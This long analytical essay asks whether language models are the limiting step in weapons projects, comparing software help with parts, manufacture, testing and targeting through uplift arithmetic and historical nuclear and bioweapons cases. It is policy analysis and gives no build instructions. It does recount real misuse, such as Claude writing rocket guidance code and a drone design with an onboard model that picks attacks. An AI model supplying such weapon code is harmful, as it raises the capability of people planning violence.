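# Is the language model the bottleneck in a weapons project? Its contribution compared with sensing, targeting and mechanical engineering

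## What does a weapons project consist of, and where can a language model help?

A physical weapon is a machine. Besides knowing how it works, its makers have to design it, write its software, get parts, build it, test it, and find a target. A language model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers questions and writes computer code. Many now also handle images and speech. Governments and AI companies worry that such models could help people build weapons they otherwise could not. How justified this worry is depends on what a model adds to each part of the work and on which part is the bottleneck, meaning the part whose improvement would most increase the chance or speed of success because it holds up the others.

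### The sentry rifle

In January 2025 news sites picked up a video of an engineer, known online as STS 3D, using ChatGPT to control a rifle on a motorised mount. *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull*, Tangermann's article for the site Futurism, compared the assembly to a washing machine in size. The engineer told ChatGPT that "we're under attack from the front left and front right" and asked it to respond. The mount turned, the rifle fired what looked like blanks, and a cheerful synthetic voice offered further help. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, cut off his access. In Tangermann's follow-up, *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, the company said its policies forbid customers to develop or use weapons with its services.

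The engineer had used OpenAI's Realtime API, a service that lets a developer's own program hold a spoken conversation with a model. OpenAI's developer guide, *Realtime conversations*, explains that the program sends events to the model and listens for the events that come back. The program's own code determines what happens next. Willison's *openai-realtime-solar-system* describes a harmless use of the same service, in which a user says "show me Mars" and the display zooms to Mars. The model handles the speech, and ordinary graphics code draws the planet.

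The rifle probably worked the same way. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*, the model interpreted the speech and returned directions that the machine could follow. The builder's mount, motors and control code did the rest, including swinging the rifle at the speed that makes the video alarming.

Gizmodo's account is partly guesswork, though. Tangermann wrote that it was still unclear how exactly the engineer had connected the model, and the engineer did not answer a request for comment. The model may have generated the movements itself or selected them from a short menu the engineer had programmed. Another clip suggests the menu. According to the news site LatestLY, it shows him telling ChatGPT to begin tracking the colour black, and the gun fires at black balloons. That sounds like a voice command that turned on existing tracking software.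 It's also unknown whether he had used ChatGPT to help write that software, which could well be a bigger contribution than the voice control. The accuracy that impressed reporters can't be measured from bullet holes, because the gun appears to have fired blanks.

Without the language model, the engineer would still have a motorised rifle, which he would control by pressing a key instead of speaking. Self-aiming guns also predate chatbots. During the Iraq war, a student named Rasmussen built a BB-gun prototype from hobby parts, and Boston University described it as shooting at any moving target its electronic eye detected.

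A much better-funded project divides the work in a similar way. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $100 million contest for software that lets a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that OpenAI's model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, integrate the weapons or have any authority over targets. In one bid, other companies supply the interface, the integration and the software that controls the drones. The division may be less clear in practice, since a diagram in the same bid puts OpenAI's software inside a box labelled "Orchestrator", between the human operator and the machine.

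### The parts of a project

The rifle and the swarm can both be divided into roughly the same parts, though the divisions are for convenience and the parts overlap in real projects.

| Part | What it covers | What text or code can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Design knowledge | Knowing what will work and choosing between designs | Explanations, calculations, criticism of a draft |
| Software | Code that reads the sensors, moves the machine and steers it | The code itself |
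| Parts and materials | Everything the builder has to buy, divert or make | Searches and paperwork, but no goods |
| Manufacture | Shaping, joining and assembling parts to a reliable standard | Instructions, but no practised hands or machines |
| Testing and integration | Making the parts work together and finding out why they don't | Simulations and a reading of the test data, but no physical test |
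| Sensing | Detecting things in the world, in bad weather and under interference | Software that interprets the signal, but no instrument |
| Targeting | Working out what to attack and where it is | Analysis, if the user has data to analyse |
| Use | Getting the weapon into place, past defences, and deciding to fire | Plans and advice |

Software is the only part of a weapons project that a language model can produce in finished form. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a set of tests by the company that makes Claude, makes a similar distinction, noting that language models cannot yet machine an airframe but can write software. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint "for now".

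In the other rows, a model can speed up the office work around a physical task, though it doesn't do the task itself. Buying parts involves a lot of correspondence, and a failed test produces data that someone has to read. How much this helps depends on how much of the delay comes from office work, which surely varies from one project to the next.

Integration deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests. A system can fail even when each part works on the bench, because vibration disturbs a sensor or an instruction arrives a moment late. The Pentagon contest allows for this. Its five phases start with software development and go on to real-world testing, The Decoder reported.

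### Finding a target and steering to it

Militaries divide the use of a weapon into six steps, called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding, as Anthropic explains it, means identifying a person, vehicle or building and learning enough about it to say what it is and why it matters. Fixing means determining where it is at a particular time. Tracking means following it as it moves. Targeting, as a step in the chain, means deciding to attack it and choosing the means. Engaging means carrying out the attack, and assessing means checking whether it worked.

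In the rifle video, the man did the finding and fixing himself by telling the machine aloud where the attackers were supposed to be. The machine only had to point and fire at stationary walls, so the demonstration skipped most of what makes the chain hard.

"Targeting" is ambiguous because people also use it for two jobs that share few skills. An intelligence analyst who does targeting identifies and locates a target before anyone uses a weapon. This job is called intelligence targeting, and it covers the find and fix steps. A weapons engineer may use the same word for making a munition land where somebody aimed it. Guidance software does this by estimating where a flying weapon is and steering it. Terminal guidance is the automatic steering over the last stretch before impact.

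The claim that "AI can do targeting" means little unless it specifies whether the AI is finding a target or guiding a weapon to it. An analyst looking for a target works from photographs, messages and records, can take hours, and may help by naming the right town. Guidance software has to bring the weapon within metres of the target, using live sensor readings and making each correction in a fraction of a second. Anthropic tested the two abilities separately. In its intelligence tests, a model has to link accounts or work out locations from pictures and posts. In its terminal-guidance test, someone has already marked the target when the simulated flight begins, so a good score is no evidence that the model can find anyone.

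### Engineer, analyst or component

People can use a language model to develop a weapon, to find targets, or as a component of the weapon itself. It may be the bottleneck in one of these uses and not in another.

During development, builders use the model as an engineer or adviser. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance code for a rocket. Speed matters fairly little in this role. A wrong answer causes a day's delay or a failed test, and the builder can ask again. The weapon can also fly without access to the model, so closing the account stops further help but leaves the builder with the code already written.

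A model used as an analyst produces names and places. The user may already own a weapon, in which case manufacturing matters little. Anthropic argues that much of people's protection from intelligence targeting has come from cost rather than secrecy, because the data was often free or cheap but the labour of searching and cross-checking it was expensive. If so, cheap analysis removes a real protection, at least for people who leave many traces online. States already use models for this general kind of work. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the US government's uses of Claude, the model his company makes.

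A human may still approve each strike in such an arrangement, but Peter Asaro, a scholar of autonomous weapons, doubts that this makes much difference. He points to Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli military systems (neither is a chatbot) that reportedly generate long lists of targets for an operator to approve. "You've automated, essentially, the targeting element," he told Scientific American. The systems still fall outside a strict definition of autonomous weapons, which covers only those that select and engage targets without human supervision.

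The sentry rifle used the model as a component, running while the weapon was in use. Such components differ in how much they decide. The rifle's model passed on a man's orders. Anthropic found a freelance team in Russia designing attack drones with a small onboard language model meant to choose between attacking, observing and returning. A component has to respond quickly and keep working when the connection drops. If it runs on a company's servers, the company can cut off access, as happened to the rifle's builder. A developer can't do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. Gizmodo noted that open models could have done the rifle's job, and one of the Los Angeles Times' sources said that the version of OpenAI's model offered for the Pentagon contest is the open one.

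In the rifle project, the language model added convenience as a component and did no work as an analyst. It could have mattered most as an engineer, but the public knows nothing about whether it was used that way.

### Who is building

The same help is worth different amounts to different people. Four kinds of actor are worth keeping apart.

- A lone individual has one person's skills, money and time, and can't do much testing without somebody noticing. The rifle's builder belongs here, though he was plainly a capable engineer and no guide to what a beginner could do.
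- A small skilled team can divide the work and usually owns some hardware. What it tends to lack is a specialist in whatever field none of its members studied. The Russian freelancers are an example.
- An armed group with a state sponsor, such as Hezbollah with Iran behind it, may receive parts, training or complete weapons. For such a group the hardest manufacturing can arrive in a crate.
- A state has factories, test ranges and intelligence services. Its shortage is more likely to be of time, or of enough good engineers and analysts to go round.

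Anthropic expects models to give groups with few resources expertise they never had, and to let states get round limits on the number of analysts and engineers they can employ. It adds that material constraints are likely to limit both in many cases. That seems a reasonable guess, but in the four weapons-development cases that Anthropic's misuse report describes, the people involved already had the hardware and the expertise to work with it. The cases are therefore evidence of what a model does for skilled people, but not of whether it would enable a novice to build weapons.

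### Marginal uplift and the baseline

Marginal uplift is how much more a person or group achieves with a language model than with the best help they would otherwise have had. That other help is the baseline, and it could be web search, open-source code, textbooks, a hired engineer or an older model. The misuse report uses "uplift" for how much more harm is done with AI than without it, and assesses it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. This is close to the definition here, but "without AI" can suggest that a person has no help at all, which is rarely true.

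A person can use a language model without gaining much capability from it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 886* concerns the suspect in the 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, who reportedly used ChatGPT to look up publicly available information. The entry's Japanese version, *インシデント 886*, adds that the answers were reportedly general and that other public sources offered the same information. In a note, an editor asks whether the case passes the database's "but-for" test, which requires the AI system to have played an important role in the chain of events. If a search engine would have served the suspect as well, ChatGPT provided almost no marginal uplift.

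Another speech program or a joystick could have controlled the rifle without a language model, and the model seems to have added very little beyond showmanship. The tracking software that could be built without one was better than one might think, given what a student had managed during the Iraq war.

The baseline for measuring uplift also changes over time. Once a capable open-weight model is free to download, it becomes part of the help everybody would have without a company's new model, so the new model adds less. The combined effect of all language models may still be growing. A company deciding whether to release a model will naturally ask how much that model adds, while a government worried about armed groups should care more about the combined effect. People can disagree about "uplift" without noticing that they are using different baselines.

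The baseline also depends on who is using the model. It should include a hired engineer only if the user can find one, pay one, and trust one not to refuse the job or call the police. A defence ministry can easily do this, but a person working alone mostly can't. The same code may therefore save the ministry a week and give the individual something they had no other way of getting.

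## How can one tell which part is the bottleneck?

The direct way to find a bottleneck is to improve one part of a project, leave the rest alone, and measure how much the whole project improves. Nobody can run that experiment across a range of real weapons projects, so people use simple formulas for how the parts combine. Three common ones can give different answers for the same project. The weakest-link formula rates the whole project by its worst part, the chain formula multiplies the parts' chances of success, and Amdahl's law adds up the time each part takes. All numbers in the worked examples are invented for illustration.

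### The weakest link

Suppose someone scores a group's ability in each area of its project from 0 to 10, and gives it 6 for software, 2 for parts, 5 for manufacture, 4 for testing and 7 for targeting. Under the weakest-link formula, the project scores 2. A language model that raises software to 10 leaves the project's score at 2. Better access to parts can raise the project's score to at most 4, because testing then becomes the limit.

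The formula suits requirements that nothing else can make up for, since a weapon that lacks an essential component doesn't work, however good its code is. It is too strict for most other requirements, because a group that is merely poor at testing still gets some benefit from better software. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, an economics paper on why incomes differ so much between countries, makes the milder claim that when inputs complement one another, a problem anywhere in a production chain can cut output substantially.

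### A chain of probabilities

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) modeled production in which the qualities of the tasks multiply together. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer gives each task a quality *q*, the share of the product's maximum value expected to remain after a worker does the task. A *q* of 0.95 could mean a 95% chance of perfect work and a 5% chance of ruining the product. Expected output is proportional to *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ, with further terms for capital and the number of tasks.

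For a weapon that either works or doesn't, each *q* becomes the probability that one stage succeeds. With the invented probabilities below, the whole project succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0036, or 0.36%.

| Stage | Chance of success (invented) | Overall chance if this stage were certain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.3 | 1.2% | 3.3-fold |
| Parts | 0.2 | 1.8% | 5-fold |
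| Manufacture | 0.4 | 0.9% | 2.5-fold |
| Testing | 0.3 | 1.2% | 3.3-fold |
| Finding and hitting the target | 0.5 | 0.72% | 2-fold |

If a language model raises the software's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.9, the overall chance triples to 1.08%. Removing the parts barrier instead would multiply the original overall chance by five, which even flawless software couldn't match. So a model can provide a lot of uplift in a part that isn't the bottleneck. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a similar pattern in biology, where models give large uplift in information and substantial uplift in design, but low and uncertain uplift over the full chain.

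The table assumes that somebody can make a stage certain to succeed, which is often unrealistic. If the best available effort raises the chance for parts only from 0.2 to 0.25, the overall chance grows by a quarter, and the language model's work on software helps far more. Which stage's improvement would help most therefore depends on the size of the improvement. Adding 0.1 to either stage's chance helps more for parts (a gain of 50%) than for software (33%), but a government choosing what to control should probably care more about the changes that are likely to happen.

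A model might also help a little with every part. If it raised each of the five chances of success by 30%, the overall chance would grow 3.7-fold, more than if it tripled the chance for software alone. A test of software alone would miss most of that gain.

Ratios can also mislead. The group in the table still fails about 99 times in 100 after its chance of success has tripled. For a group with a 0.9 chance of success at every stage except software, the same improvement in software raises the overall chance from 20% to 59%. Both groups triple their chance, but the first gains less than one percentage point and the second gains 39. Kremer proves that better work at one task is worth more when the other tasks go well, and concludes that skilled workers end up working together. On this arithmetic, good software should raise the chance of success by the most percentage points in groups that already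 do everything else well. That counts against the common worry that novices gain most, although novices may still matter because there are many more of them.

### Trying again

Few builders give up after one failure. If each try has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 41% in five tries and 65% in ten, because the chance of failing every time is 0.9 raised to the number of tries. Repeated tries help the group in the table much less. At 0.36% per try, ten tries give it a 3.5% chance, and it would need 193 tries for an even chance. Better software cuts that number to 64, and removing the parts barrier cuts it to 39. But each try takes a complete weapon, and an armed group that can afford 39 of them is not short of parts.

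A project's bottleneck is likely to be a late, expensive stage that the builder can't easily repeat. A failed software build takes some time at a computer, while a failed flight can destroy the vehicle. If each attempt at the software has a 0.3 chance of success and the builder can make five, the stage succeeds 83% of the time without a language model, so a model that raises this to 90% adds very little. Late mistakes also destroy more of the work already done. In a version of Kremer's theory where workers do the tasks in sequence and catch faults before wasting more effort on a defective item, the best workers therefore do the late stages. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands.

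The figures for repeated tries assume that each try is independent of the last. If instead one group in ten understands the problem and always succeeds, while the other nine never do, the average chance of success per try is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success in five tries is also only 10%. Real groups fall somewhere between these two cases, and they also learn. A language model that explains why a test failed could improve the next attempt, and this may help more than its contribution to the first one.

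### When the stages affect one another

Multiplying the stages' chances of success also assumes that the stages succeed or fail independently, as Kremer assumes of different workers' mistakes. This is doubtful across a population of weapons projects, because a team that is competent at one stage tends to be competent at others. Kremer's result that skilled people tend to work together is a reason to expect this.

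In the extreme case, the stages in the table are perfectly correlated because a single trait, such as engineering skill, decides them all. Only the top 20% of groups can get the parts, but all of those groups can also complete every other stage. The overall chance then equals the chance of passing the hardest stage, which is 20% instead of 0.36%, although no stage has become easier. Raising software to 0.9 gains nothing, because every group that can get the parts already had adequate software.

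A stage is less of an obstacle than it looks if the group has another way to complete it. Suppose a group can try both to write its own software, with a 30% chance of success, and to adapt open-source code, with a 60% chance, and the two efforts fail independently. Its chance of getting working software is 72%. A language model that raises the first figure to 90% brings the total to 96%, so the project's chance of success rises by a third, whereas it would triple if the group could only write its own software. Physical stages can have substitutes too. For example, a group whose sponsor delivers finished weapons doesn't need to manufacture them.

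Work on one stage also takes time away from the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds to Kremer's formula a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. For the group in the table, suppose the language model raises software to 0.9, and the group spends the hours saved in the workshop, raising manufacture from 0.4 to 0.5 and testing from 0.3 to 0.4. The overall chance of success is then 1.8%, the same as if the parts barrier had been removed. Help with software could therefore matter almost as much as help with the bottleneck for a small team whose scarcest resource is its own time. It would matter less to a state that can assign different people to each job.

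This is also a reason not to judge a model by how many steps of a project it can do. Gans and Goldfarb argue that indices that average automation across tasks give wrong results when the tasks depend on one another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the order of the steps matters as well as the share that AI can do.

### Time

A project that is certain to succeed can still take ten years. The standard tool for analysing speed is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster.

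Suppose a project takes ten months, three of them spent on software. A language model that makes the software work ten times faster cuts those three months to about nine days and the whole project to 7.3 months, a speed-up of 1.37 times. Even if the model wrote the software instantly, the project would still take seven months, a speed-up of 1.43 times. If waiting for parts takes five of the ten months, halving that wait would speed up the project 1.33 times, nearly as much as the tenfold improvement in software.

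Amdahl (1967) argued against the idea that many processors working in parallel would soon replace the single fast one. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. He thought that a special-purpose machine might halve this share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size, so parallel processing could raise speed only five to seven times. He also remarked that engineers had overcome one obstacle after another, even though it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the current ones. A bottleneck identified this year may therefore be gone in five years.

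The law applies to jobs done one after another. If programming takes three months and the parts take five months to arrive, and both start at the same time, finishing the programming early saves no time. But software tends to need more work after each failed test, so its real share of the project may be larger than the time spent on the first version. Builders with a fast programmer may also attempt a more ambitious design, which increases the total work.

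Working faster can raise the chance of success if the builders use the time saved to try again. In five years, the ten-month project allows six tries and the 7.3-month project allows eight. If each try has a 10% chance of success, the two extra tries raise the chance of at least one success from 47% to 57%. That gain is useful but modest for a tenfold improvement.

### Why the baseline can decide the answer

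The main example uses a software baseline of 0.3. Most of the results depend on this figure, and changing it can change both the uplift and which part is the bottleneck.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around this problem for open-weight models. They define marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. An analyst following the framework works through six steps:

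1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list, they found six incomplete. They concluded that those six were not enough on their own to show an increased risk, not that they were wrong. In their own two worked cases, they judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models made such images of specific people much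 easier to produce. Those judgements are about the models of early 2024 and are now more dated than the method.

The framework compares a world with the model to a world without it, but it has no step for identifying which stage of an attack is hardest. In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues observe that access to information may not be a major barrier to a biological attack, and that the stronger interventions may lie further downstream. If so, even a model that greatly improved on web search would add little risk.

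Which part is the bottleneck can depend on what help a group would have without the language model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an armed group with a state sponsor has a 0.9 chance of success with parts, 0.9 with manufacture, 0.6 with testing and 0.5 with finding and hitting the target. With only web search, its chance of success with software is 0.3, so software is the bottleneck. A language model that raises this to 0.9 triples the group's overall chance, from 7% to 22%. But if the sponsor would have lent the group an engineer who raised the software figure to 0.8, targeting is the bottleneck, and the same language model increases the overall chance by only an eighth.

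Researchers choose different baselines. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines "material uplift" relative to publicly available research and tools. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI, so its estimates cover the combined effect of all models. Experts then translate evidence such as benchmark scores into changes in each factor of the risk, including the chance that each step of an attack succeeds. A computer simulation draws many samples from the experts' ranges and combines them, so the final estimate reflects their uncertainty. This approach is sensible, but the numbers are still expert judgements, which can be easy to forget after a long calculation.

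### A worked case from nuclear proliferation

Allison and Herzog (2025) use a formal model in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* to ask how often states might start secret nuclear weapons programmes that nobody detects. They think AI shortens design work quickly, while physics and the throughput of material "impose hard stops".

The model has two indices. *P* stands for the technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret, including AI, 3D printing and precision machining. *D* stands for the technologies that help others detect it. In 2025 *P* is 20 and *D* is 50. *P* then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which represents the material limits, and *D* rises by 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven. The gap between them determines the chance of detection:

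chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × (*P* − *D*)))

Detection is nearly certain when *D* is well ahead of *P*, but its probability falls towards a minimum of 10% when *P* is well ahead. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide and run the model with three growth rates for *P*. They also test an early, large investment in detection, and a version with up to four times as many attempts once *P* is far ahead.

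| Scenario | Assumed doubling time of *P* | Undetected attempts in ten years | With large detection investment | With opportunistic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 |

They conclude that better detection can contain the risk if the enabling technologies grow moderately. If those technologies grow very fast, governments would do better to control them or to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

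One can recover the basic results almost without a computer. Soon after *P* overtakes *D*, detection drops to its 10% floor, after which each year adds about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected attempts. *P* overtakes *D* after about 6.3 years in the slowest scenario, 4.4 in the middle one and 1.1 in the fastest. Multiplying the years that remain by 0.045 gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40. The basic results therefore depend almost entirely on when the two assumed curves cross.

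Those curves are only loosely based on real data. The 25-month doubling time comes from the long-run trend in computer chips and the interval between the releases of GPT-4 and a later OpenAI model, o3. The 7-month figure comes from a trend in some AI capabilities. Neither figure measures growth in the ability to build a bomb. The rate of attempts is better supported, because it roughly matches the number of secret programmes begun and discovered since 1991, though that count omits any that stayed hidden. Allison and Herzog say they chose the steepness of the detection curve to match a 90% detection target used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. However, their equation gives almost 100% at the starting gap of 30 points.

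The ceiling matters most for the bottleneck question. Allison and Herzog call it a "stylized proxy" for material limits and test values from 100 to 140. *D* never rises above 59, or 82 with the large investment, so *P* can rise well above *D* under every ceiling they test. The ceiling is therefore too high to affect the result. The paper does not establish that 120 is a better figure than 45, and with a ceiling of 45 in the fastest scenario, the same equations give fewer than 0.01 undetected attempts in ten years, instead of 0.40.

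A single index for AI and manufacturing has a similar effect. When *P* doubles every seven months, design and production ability double together, so the model can't represent design improving faster than production. One can instead split *P* into design and material production, start both at 20, and apply the weakest-link formula. If design grows at the fastest rate and material production at the slowest, the ten-year figure falls from 0.40 to 0.17, and transformative AI makes no difference compared with limited AI. This version is probably too strict, since AI could also help with production, but it uses the same growth rates and gives the opposite result about how much AI matters.

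So the conclusion depends on the assumptions, which the data does little to constrain. Allison and Herzog do say that the index is a way to structure the analysis and not a prediction. Their equations count programmes that escape detection, whether or not the bomb works. Their background to the model has better evidence on the bottleneck. Making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, takes large facilities or gives off detectable emissions, whereas final assembly can take place in a small laboratory. That is why inspectors have long concentrated on the material.

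## What held earlier weapons programmes back: knowledge, skill or materials?

Long before language models, some weapons programmes got very good information from libraries, spies or friendly governments that handed over their blueprints. Most of these programmes still didn't move fast, as they should have if knowledge had been the bottleneck. People disagree about what slowed them down.

### Three physicists and a library

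In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design an atomic bomb without using secret information. American officials were worried about which state would get the bomb next, the "Nth country", and nobody had looked closely at how little such a state would need. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, has published as much of the record of this Nth Country Experiment as the US government will release.

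David Dobson and David Pipkorn had finished their doctorates that year, as had Robert Selden, who joined them in 1965. Pipkorn left in 1966. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes the three as typical recruits, who arrived without training in several branches of physics that bomb designers rely on. They could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory's staff to run calculations or experiments. Questions and answers went through a committee in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret through a facial expression. The staff answered only what the physicists asked. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who helped set the rules, compared them to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston but doesn't tell the tourist he is facing the wrong way.

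The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The physicists delivered their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years, almost half of which they spent writing reports. They could have finished sooner if they had not picked the harder of two basic kinds of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

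Nobody built the bomb. In April 1967 the laboratory's test group told the designers to assume that it had gone off, and gave them the results of this hypothetical test. According to Dobson, Frank later told them that the real thing would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of Hiroshima. The people who gave this verdict were qualified to do so, but outsiders cannot check it because most of the technical assessment is still secret. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012) rates the achievement less highly. It offers the hunch that three more experienced physicists would get a different result, and adds that designing a bomb on paper is nothing compared with producing the material, making the parts and surviving the assembly.

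Frank and his colleagues deliberately left out engineering, fabrication and the production of nuclear material, which he called the first major technical problem. A costing attached to the experiment's summary report estimated that the plant to make the material would cost about $60 million in the money of the time, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. Even a perfect design assistant would have saved this imaginary country only about three person-years of work, which is very little for a project that employs hundreds.

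That doesn't mean anyone could have done the design. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had a weapons laboratory's staff to do their calculations, and they noted some possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature. The physicists felt that "a major part of the problem was to come up with the right questions". Livermore's staff were careful to withhold anything the physicists hadn't asked about, whereas a language model's answers often include such information. A model might therefore well help weaker designers, though design is the cheapest part of the project.

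### The argument from tacit knowledge

Frank told his audiences that after the Second World War many people believed the atomic bomb had a secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper. He thought most technical people would say that understanding is much harder to pass on than blueprints.

The University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) later developed this idea in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argue that weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb*, their newspaper article on the same research, compares this skill to riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches a child by handing over a list of instructions. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if the world stopped designing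 nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the bomb would be partly "uninvented", and anyone who wanted it back would have to repeat much of the original learning.

The evidence is mostly historical. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, expected the design to be easy once they had the material. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand people, many of them doing engineering work that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union then obtained a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but copying it took four years, slightly longer than making the original. Although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, Britain's attempt at a copy also took longer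 than the Manhattan Project and produced a noticeably different bomb.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American designers, who by then had computer programs of up to a million lines for simulating a nuclear explosion. The designers insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country had full experience of the work.

It is hard to say how much of the Soviet delay came from missing skill. The Soviet Union also had to create a plutonium industry in a country the war had devastated, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge took a massive effort. If the plutonium would have taken four years anyway, the designers' struggles during that time may not have delayed the programme at all.

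*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, describes two other cases that better separate the effect of skill from that of materials. The United States opened Livermore as its second weapons laboratory in 1952, and the designers there had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests still failed, one so badly that it left the test tower standing. Pakistan reportedly received blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982. Dennis thinks this help did little to speed up the Pakistani bomb, because Pakistan's engineers still had to learn how to build one.

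If the reports are accurate, the Pakistani case is the best evidence for the thesis, since the country had both the drawings and the material and still had years of work to do. But both cases have other possible explanations. Livermore's designers were deliberately trying novel materials and techniques, which would probably have failed more often whoever used them, and a government may develop a bomb slowly for political reasons.

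### Buying, relearning and writing down

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This covers both skills that could be written down but haven't been, which a language model might help with, and skills that nobody can put into words, which a model can't have learned from its training text. The historical cases rarely show which kind of skill was missing.

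Dennis describes several ways round the problem. Manufacturers can build skill into equipment. Copying DNA used to require a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. In the 1930s, physicists generally needed a student of the inventor to build an early type of particle accelerator, despite the published papers. Today companies sell accelerators to industry. A state can also hire people with the skill, as Iran appears to have done by bringing in a former Soviet weapons scientist. Or it can relearn everything through trial and error, which is how the Soviet Union and Britain got their bombs.

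Countries that buy equipment don't always have the skill to use it. Iraq was among the most successful buyers of nuclear equipment, and MacKenzie and Spinardi note that it still needed time to learn to operate what it had bought. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan reportedly promised Libya a complete production system for nuclear weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it.

He concludes that missing tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but that it causes more early failures, higher costs and delay. This seems right for states. MacKenzie and Spinardi, arguing from the other side, similarly concede that nothing in their research rules out somebody building a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts. For a small group the difference between slowing and stopping is less clear, because it may run out of money before it has learned enough from its failures.

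A language model can't give a group a practised technician's feel for the work, but it could reduce the number of attempts they need by explaining failures. The history of earlier programmes can't show whether it does this well enough to matter, and laboratory trials with novices are better evidence.

### Biology and bad management

Biological weapons seem to depend even more on tacit knowledge. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so written instructions leave more to the skill of the person following them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists for her 2014 book *Barriers to bioweapons*. She regards lack of access to specialised expertise as the greatest barrier to making such weapons.

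Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons*, credits the earlier work of Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security, with identifying the role of tacit knowledge in this field. She complained that American threat assessments concentrated on materials, equipment and published science and paid too little attention to the people who would have to do the work. Adalja, a physician, used to make the point about tacit knowledge in his own talks. Audiences almost always asked him why no large biological attack had happened, and his own answer did not satisfy him until he read Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book.

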